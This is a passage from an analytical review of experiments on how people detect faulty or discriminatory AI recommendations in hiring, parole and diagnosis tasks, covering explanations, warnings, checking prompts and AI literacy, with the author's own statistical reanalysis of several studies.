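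The less fair people thought the AI was, the more often they overrode it, from 31% of recommendations among those who rated it fairest to 52% among those who rated it least fair. But overrides of correct and wrong recommendations increased at about the same rate. Accuracy was 59% without explanations, 57% with job-related words and 58% with gendered words, with no significant difference between the groups. In signal detection terms, gendered words seem to have lowered people's threshold for objecting without improving their ability to tell correct recommendations from wrong ones.

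Explanations still affected fairness. Without them, people mislabelled 41% of the women professors as teachers but only 22% of the men. Explanations based on gendered words cut this gap from 19 percentage points to 10, while those based on job-related words widened it. The gender gap in teachers mislabelled as professors also narrowed with gendered words and widened with job-related ones.

Gendered words narrowed the gap partly because people demoted fewer women and partly because they demoted more men. The explanations are therefore an improvement if the aim is to spread mistakes evenly, but not if it is to help people find the recommendations that are wrong. The approach would also backfire with a system whose errors went against stereotypes, because people would correct in the wrong direction.

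A company could hide discrimination by showing users explanations that include only features that seem legitimate. This would make the system seem fairer and lead users to override it less. Schoeffer and colleagues cite earlier work showing that designers can build explanations that conceal a model's use of sensitive features.

### An explanation that leaves out the real reason

Kuhl and Bush (2025), in *When Bias Backfires*, tested an explanation of this kind, although they were not studying deception. Participants made 60 hiring decisions, each between two candidates with a photograph and scores for experience, education, references and soft skills. They made the first 20 without AI, the next 20 with an AI's recommendations, and the last 20 without AI.

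In the middle stage, 14 of the 20 pairs were a man and a woman. In these pairs, the AI always recommended the man to half of the participants and always recommended the woman to the rest. Some participants also saw a counterfactual explanation, such as that the AI would have recommended candidate B if B's education score had been higher. These explanations were false because the AI chose by gender, regardless of scores. The researchers created them by picking a score on which the rejected candidate was weaker.

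Only eight of the 294 participants in Kuhl and Bush's main analysis mentioned any systematic bias when asked whether they had noticed anything about the AI. The rate was much higher in Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach's experiment, but they named the bias in their question. Kuhl and Bush's question was open-ended and optional, so some participants may have noticed the bias without writing it down.

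Another 51 people tried to work out the AI's rule and suggested, for instance, that it gave extra weight to education or preferred the candidate on the left. They looked for a cause in what was on the screen, and the explanations encouraged them to look at the scores. Participants followed the AI about 70% of the time when candidates were similarly qualified. The explanations did not significantly change this or how much people trusted the AI.

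The explanations did seem to affect the last 20 decisions. People who had seen no explanations became more likely to choose the gender the AI had favoured, while those who had seen them became less likely to. The interaction was statistically significant (p = 0.003). Kuhl and Bush suggest that the explanations made people unconsciously aware of the bias, which led them to overcompensate for it.

That would be surprising, since the explanations never mentioned gender. Another possibility is that the explanations created some sympathy for the group that kept losing, because they repeatedly drew attention to how close the rejected candidate had come. No direct evidence supports either account.

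The result also needs to be replicated. To exclude the influence of qualifications, the researchers counted only choices between candidates with equal total scores, which left 130 people in four groups. Given how widely the scores varied, each person probably faced only one or two such choices before the AI stage and one or two after it. If the reversal is real, it would be a reason not to rely on explanations to remove bias, because people would have replaced the AI's bias with the opposite one. It would also contrast with the property study by Bauer and colleagues, in which people applied the patterns an AI had explained to later decisions instead of reversing them.

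### Showing bias between groups

The explanations discussed so far described individual recommendations. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested an explanation that instead showed the AI's overall bias between ethnic groups and how much each feature contributed to it. This study has the most favourable results for explanations.

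Forty-eight Americans, half Black and half White, decided whether to grant parole to people with real criminal histories but invented identities. Each participant decided without AI, with an AI's recommendations, and with recommendations plus the explanation of bias, in varying order. For each participant and condition, the researchers calculated the gap between the shares of Black and White candidates who were denied parole, and did the same for men and women. They ignored the direction of the gap so that opposite biases would not cancel out.

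The average gap by race fell from 27 percentage points without AI to 14 with the explained AI, and the gap by sex fell from 23 to 12. Most other fairness measures also improved significantly. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60%.

The design makes these results hard to interpret, because participants made 8 decisions without AI, 16 with the AI and 32 with the explained AI. A gap that ignores direction tends to shrink as decisions are added, even for someone with no bias at all. Imagine a person who decides every case by tossing a coin. With four candidates from each group, she might easily deny parole to three from one and one from the other, a gap of 50 points. With 16 from each, such a lopsided result is very unlikely. If there are *m* candidates in each group, her expected gap is

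C(2m, m) / 4^m

where C(2m, m) is the number of ways to choose *m* things from 2*m*. The last column of the table gives the result of this calculation. The other figures are from the study.

| Condition | Decisions | Gap by race | Gap by sex | Gap expected from coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8 | 27.1 | 22.9 | 27.3 |
| AI | 16 | 18.8 | 18.8 | 19.6 |
| AI with explanation of bias | 32 | 14.4 | 11.7 | 14.0 |

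The number of decisions alone could therefore have produced almost all of the improvement. It would also explain why the gap by sex shrank even though the explanations concerned only ethnic bias. Real participants did not decide at random, however, and chance would produce smaller gaps for someone who consistently denied parole to people with long records, so some of the measured bias may be genuine. Daish and colleagues report that a simulation before the study found no significant effect of the differing numbers of decisions, but the calculation here suggests that the effect is too large to dismiss.

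Even if the improvement is real, it shows little about whether explanations help users recognise discrimination, because the AI's recommendations contained none for participants to recognise. The researchers balanced the recommendations so that each type of candidate received each kind of recommendation equally often, which also meant that the AI was right only half the time. They generated the explanations from random numbers, so even an explanation that showed strong bias was unrelated to the recommendation beside it.

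The researchers describe the gain in fairness from adding explanations to the AI as marginal. Explanations had no significant effect on automation bias, with participants agreeing with the AI 57% of the time with explanations and 59% without. From the explanations, participants correctly identified the level of bias 65% of the time and the disadvantaged group 60% of the time. They also found the version with explanations significantly harder to use.

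A fairer test of group-level explanations would give people the same number of decisions in every condition and pair a system that discriminates with accurate figures about its bias. It would also need a system that treats groups equally, to check that people weren't objecting more often whether or not the system discriminated.

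## What helps users recognise faulty recommendations?

Warning people that an AI makes mistakes is the best-supported remedy, although the results are uneven. In two of three experiments, people who had read a warning followed fewer faulty recommendations and rejected sound ones only slightly more often, if at all. In the third, the warning made no clear difference while the AI was in use. Other remedies helped less. Telling people to check made them read more but did not improve their choices, and a short text about ChatGPT mainly led students to reject good advice. All of these experiments used ordinary errors, not discriminatory advice.

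Remedies can change what users expect of the AI, how much effort they put into checking, when they see its recommendation, or how much they know about AI. A remedy improves recognition only if it raises users' sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell faulty recommendations from sound ones, and does not just make them readier to object.

### Errors that outlast the AI

People can pick up a faulty system's mistakes and may keep making them after the system is removed. Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, asked 86 medical students to diagnose a made-up disease from pictures of tissue. Each picture mixed dark and light cells. Some students learned that a majority of dark cells meant the patient had the disease, and others learned that a majority of light cells did.

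Half of the students classified 60 samples with recommendations from a simulated AI. The recommendations were correct for 50 samples but wrong for all ten in which 40% of the cells were dark. The other half classified 60 samples without AI. Everyone then classified 25 more without AI. Five of these had equal numbers of dark and light cells, so the rule did not determine a correct answer. Nobody received feedback in either stage.

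| | Used the AI at first | Never used the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on the AI's faulty type of sample, first stage | 35% | 1% |
| Errors on the same type, second stage | 26% | 1% |
| Evenly mixed samples classified in the direction of the AI's error | 76% | 39% |

The students who worked alone made almost no errors, so the right answer was easy to see. Those who had used the AI still got about a quarter of these samples wrong after the AI was removed, and they made the same mistake on samples it had never classified. They made slightly fewer errors than the other group on the other types of sample, but there was almost no room for improvement on those.

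Vicente and colleagues suggest that the students worked out the AI's rule by repeatedly seeing the same kind of sample with the same label. Some may instead have stuck with their own earlier answers, since they had no reason to think those were wrong. Either way, if a hospital switched off the system, its staff would still make some of the system's errors.

The researchers use "bias" to mean a systematic error, with no ethical connotation. The closest evidence of discrimination comes from Kuhl and Bush's hiring experiment, in which people who had seen no explanations continued to favour the gender the AI had favoured. MIT News reports a different kind of lasting harm from research at MIT, where people who relied on AI to verify facts became 15% worse at detecting fake news without it. They may have lost practice rather than copied the AI's mistakes.

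### Warnings about the AI's mistakes

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) used the same task to test whether warnings prevent this. In their first experiment, with 175 university students, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about accuracy. In the second, 198 people used the AI, and half first read that AI systems "are not infallible, they can also be biased and make erroneous recommendations". The third experiment, with 243 people, repeated the second and added a group that read the warning but worked without AI.

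The table shows how often people followed the AI's faulty recommendations and how often they made the same errors after the AI was no longer available. The middle column shows how often they rejected a sound recommendation on samples equally close to an even mixture. The figures for the second experiment are averages across two versions of the task.

| What people read | Followed faulty advice | Rejected sound advice | Repeated the error without AI |
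|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: 20% wrong | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Experiment 1: 80% correct | 20% | 6% | 13% |
| Experiment 1: nothing on accuracy | 29% | 5% | 19% |
| Experiment 2: warning | 17% | 6% | 14% |
| Experiment 2: no warning | 30% | 6% | 28% |
| Experiment 3: warning | 32% | 5% | 15% |
| Experiment 3: no warning | 35% | 3% | 24% |

In the first two experiments, the warning seems to have improved people's sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell faulty recommendations from sound ones. I estimated sensitivity roughly from these averages. In the first experiment, it was 2.6 for the group that read "20% wrong" and 2.2 for the group that read nothing about accuracy. In the second, it was 2.5 with the warning and 2.1 without. In the third, it was 2.1 with the warning and 2.3 without, so the warning did not help.

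The task made faulty recommendations unusually easy to catch after a warning, because anyone who looked again could see which colour was in the majority. A recruiter who looks again at two similar candidates may still not know which is better.

The evidence that warnings stop people from inheriting the AI's errors is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the first experiment, the groups did not differ significantly after the AI was removed. The only significant difference between groups was in the second half of the AI stage, between those who read "20% wrong" and those who read nothing about accuracy. Vicente and Matute recommend telling people the error rate rather than the success rate, but the group told the error rate did not differ significantly from the group told the success rate.

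The best evidence comes from the second experiment, in which warned participants made about half as many errors as unwarned participants across both stages combined. The gap did not shrink noticeably when the AI was removed.

In the third experiment, the later error rates of the warned and unwarned groups (15% and 24%) did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that the warning worked. Vicente and Matute conclude that it protected people because only the unwarned group made significantly more errors than people who had never used the AI (6%). In the first two experiments, the warnings did not detectably change how people classified the evenly mixed samples.

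It is unclear why the same warning had so much less effect during the AI stage of the third experiment. Those participants also read a note on when the AI would be on or off, which may have distracted them from the warning, or the two groups of recruits may have differed.

Participants in these experiments were also asked whether they had detected errors in the AI's recommendations. In the second experiment, 93% of warned participants said they had, compared with 82% of the others, a significant difference. In the third, the figures were 85% and 81%. Some people may have said yes because the question suggested it, and there was no comparison group with an error-free AI to show how many would have said yes anyway. But participants also estimated the AI's error rate fairly accurately. In the first experiment, those who had read nothing about accuracy gave an average estimate of 22%, when the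 actual rate was 17%.

Most unwarned participants seem to have known that the AI made mistakes, but as a group they still followed about a third of its faulty recommendations. People can know that a system makes mistakes without recognising a particular one. Individual results varied widely, which suggests that some people followed nearly all of the faulty recommendations while many followed none. People who followed more of them also thought the AI was more helpful. They may have followed the recommendations because they trusted the AI, or thought well of it because they never noticed that the recommendations were wrong.

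### Getting people to check

A warning can also include a request for more effort. *Check the box! How to deal with automation bias* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) tested this in a task much closer to recruitment. Acting as recruiters, 93 people, mostly psychology students, chose five of ten applicants for each of two management jobs, with up to ten minutes per job. A dashboard rated the applicants. For each job, it overrated two people who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one whose academic title it had not recognised. Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' profiles.

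All participants read general information about the dashboard. One group was also told that similar systems had made errors and that it was essential to check all relevant information. Another group was also told that European data protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to answer questions about their reasons. Separately, half the participants saw a single percentage score for each applicant, and the rest saw ratings for education, abilities and personality.

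| | General information | Warning about errors | Reminder of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed profile pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of five, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of five, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Rating of their own decisions (1 to 5) | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

The warning nearly doubled the number of detailed pages that people opened for the first job, but it did not significantly improve their choices for either job. Everyone had to choose exactly five applicants, so rejecting more of the dashboard's suggestions could raise the score only if the replacements were better. The score therefore measures whether people could tell good suggestions from bad, and on this evidence the warning did not help them do so.

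One reason may be that people checked the wrong things. For the second job, people read significantly more of the applicants' conversations with a chatbot, but no other checking increased significantly. These conversations contained answers to a personality questionnaire and none of the planted errors. A recruiter who follows a general instruction to check everything could similarly spend her time on a candidate's hobbies and miss that he has no licence.

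There may also have been little room for improvement, because people with only general information already chose, on average, more than four of the five suitable applicants. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a modest improvement. People who opened more of the detailed pages did choose better (the correlations were 0.49 and 0.34), but this doesn't show that making people read more would improve their judgement, because more careful people may both read more and judge better.

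The warned group rated their own decisions significantly higher than the group with general information. Part of the reason is that two of the four questions were about whether people had considered all the information and whether they had checked the dashboard's assessments. A manager who relied on such ratings would still conclude that the warning had improved hiring.

The reminder of responsibility had no detectable effect on checking or choices, although people who read it reported feeling more responsible. Kupfer and colleagues point out that participants in experiments already expect someone to evaluate them, so a reminder may add little. They also cite earlier research in which people performed better when they were responsible for how they reached a decision, but not when they were responsible for its outcome.

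How the ratings were displayed made no difference to the choices either. People spent less time on the opening screen when it showed a single score, but they opened just as many other pages. The abstract recommends less aggregated data to improve decisions, but the results on decision quality do not support this.

Kupfer and colleagues also suggest planting errors in a working system and pointing them out when users miss them, because earlier studies found that people checked more after experiencing a system's failures in training. Telling users about the errors they missed may be essential, because in Beck and colleagues' emissions task, people whose first three figures from the AI were all wrong were no warier afterwards.

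### Leaving out the recommendation

Designers can instead change when people see the AI's conclusion, or leave it out. Recommendation-driven systems offer an answer, while hypothesis-driven systems only help users explore the evidence and alternative interpretations. Benk and Miller compared the two in their experiment on spotting themes in sets of words. The 290 participants did ten puzzles with feedback and then ten without.

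The five versions were no AI, a recommendation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, a recommendation with tools for exploring other interpretations, and the tools alone. The AI was right 70% of the time. All three versions with a recommendation lowered people's threshold for saying that a theme was present, even the one with the exploration tools. The threshold of people given only the tools did not differ significantly from that of people with no AI.

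People with a lower threshold for reporting a theme, called the criterion, miss fewer themes but wrongly report more. For example, someone with a sensitivity of 1 and a criterion of 1.16, the baseline in Benk and Miller's statistical model, would find 25% of the themes that were present and wrongly report 5% of those that were not. If explained recommendations lowered that person's criterion by 0.34, the average effect, those figures would rise to 37% and 9%. For a forensic analyst looking for suspects, the researchers' example, this would mean catching more guilty people but accusing nearly twice as many innocent ones.

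Benk and Miller call this shift a "hidden bias". Whether it is harmful depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. Their participants were initially very reluctant to say yes, so the recommendations moved them closer to a neutral threshold, which might be an improvement when searching for dangerous tumours. The shift is still a problem if nobody chose the new threshold or knows that it has changed.

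The case for hypothesis-driven designs is also less clear than the comparison with the no-AI group suggests. Leaving out the recommendation lowered the criterion by 0.09 (not significant), while a plain recommendation lowered it by 0.19 (significant). These effects differ by only 0.10, with standard errors of about 0.06, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The contrast with explained recommendations is more convincing.

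The researchers conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, but their "experts" were members of the public who knew more about the task, not professionals. More knowledgeable people were better at telling whether a theme was present, but their knowledge did not predict their threshold for judging it present. To show that recommendations shift experts and novices equally, the researchers would have to compare the size of the shift at different levels of knowledge. The result does suggest that knowing a subject well does not guarantee a stable standard of evidence.

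A hypothesis-driven design gives people no recommendations, so it cannot help them recognise faulty ones. It avoids the problem, but people took 48.5 seconds per puzzle with it, compared with 28.9 seconds with a plain recommendation. A recruiter with four minutes for five résumés has 48 seconds for each. MIT News reports a similar contrast in learning, where AI that gives direct answers is more likely to foster reliance than AI that asks questions.

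A less drastic option is to have people make their own decision before they see the AI's. Kupfer and colleagues cite a study in which recruiters who saw an automated ranking only after processing the applicants' information were more satisfied with their decisions and felt more capable than those who saw it first, but this doesn't show that they caught more faults. In Röthlingshöfer and colleagues' experiment, people chose a diagnosis first and still changed it 46% of the time when the AI disagreed. We can't tell whether choosing first helped, because nobody in the experiment saw the AI's answer first.

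### Teaching people about AI

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a short lesson with 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. Nineteen spent about four minutes reading a text on how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it well. The other 17 read only a brief introduction. All of them then worked on eight mathematical puzzles, each shown with an answer from ChatGPT that they could accept or replace with another. Half of ChatGPT's answers were wrong.

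| | Course | Brief introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a wrong answer | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Rejected a correct answer | 36.8% | 19.1% |

Students who took the course rejected significantly more correct answers, and the fall in over-reliance was not significant. By a rough calculation from the averages, the course lowered the criterion from 0.51 to 0.15, making students more willing to object, and sensitivity fell from 0.73 to 0.37. With so few students and puzzles, the fall in sensitivity could well be chance, but there is no sign of an improvement.

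Students who took longer over their decisions also rejected more answers, both correct and incorrect. When they rejected one of ChatGPT's wrong answers, they found the right one only 32% of the time, close to the rate expected from guessing. Many of them probably could not solve the puzzles, and someone who can't work out the answer has little basis for deciding which advice to distrust. The course also did not significantly increase how much students felt they knew about ChatGPT's limitations, which is the knowledge most relevant to catching its errors.

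Other short texts have worked better. Puppart and Aru cite a warning about an AI's weaker performance on unfamiliar data, which reduced over-reliance, and a five-minute lesson, which reduced both over-reliance and the rejection of good advice. The warning told people when the AI was likely to fail, which is more useful for telling good recommendations from faulty ones than a reminder that it sometimes fails. Longer teaching may help too. AI for Education's *How AI Literacy Changes Student Use of AI* describes a study of 116 middle-school pupils, in which the 76 who attended a two-hour workshop were modestly more accurate at judging whether an AI's answers were correct.

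People who know more about AI do not consistently judge it better. Kim and Ryoo (2026), in *The literacy paradox*, found that AI literacy can amplify biases in how people evaluate news articles written by AI. Confirmation bias may explain this, since people who know more about AI have more arguments to defend what they already think of its writing.

By contrast, *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) found that readers who rated their own AI literacy higher reacted less negatively when they learned that an author had used AI. This milder reaction is an improvement only if other readers reacted too harshly. Neither finding shows whether AI-literate readers are better at noticing that an article is wrong.

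Knowing about AI can also make people overconfident. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports that people with higher AI literacy overestimated their own performance with ChatGPT more than others did. Learning about AI may just make people more suspicious. *Echoes of Doubt* (2025) reports that information about generative AI made news less believable, which would protect readers from false stories but also make them doubt true ones. Leffrang and colleagues found a more useful pattern among programmers. Those with higher AI literacy were especially reluctant to take bad advice, but the researchers did not assign literacy at random, so the experiment can't show that literacy caused the reluctance.

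### Remedies for discriminatory advice

Researchers have tested other remedies on discriminatory advice, with mixed results. People who were given explanations made fairer lending decisions when they were also told about the model's bias. But in Gaudeul and colleagues' study, professionals who received a similar disclosure did not follow a discriminatory AI any less than a fair one. Neither highlighting gendered words nor giving people an implicit association test clearly helped them identify the faulty recommendations.

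The remedies in this section might not help users recognise discrimination. In the tissue task and the dashboard experiment, each fault was visible in the individual case, as a majority of dark cells or a missing qualification. A warning to recheck the résumé will help recruiters notice faults like these. It will help much less when recommendations favour men over equally qualified women, because recruiters would then need a warning to compare the recommendations for the two groups.

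Researchers could also easily overestimate how well a general warning worked if they measured only the gap in acceptance rates between groups. Suppose a system recommends 60% of group A and 48% of an equally qualified group B, and a warning makes the recruiter so distrustful that she reverses a quarter of its recommendations at random. She would then accept 55% of group A and 49% of group B. The gap would have halved, from 12 percentage points to six, although she had no idea that the system was treating the groups differently. To find out whether she had recognised the discrimination, the researchers would have to ask her which group the system was disadvantaging, and put the same question to people using a fair system.
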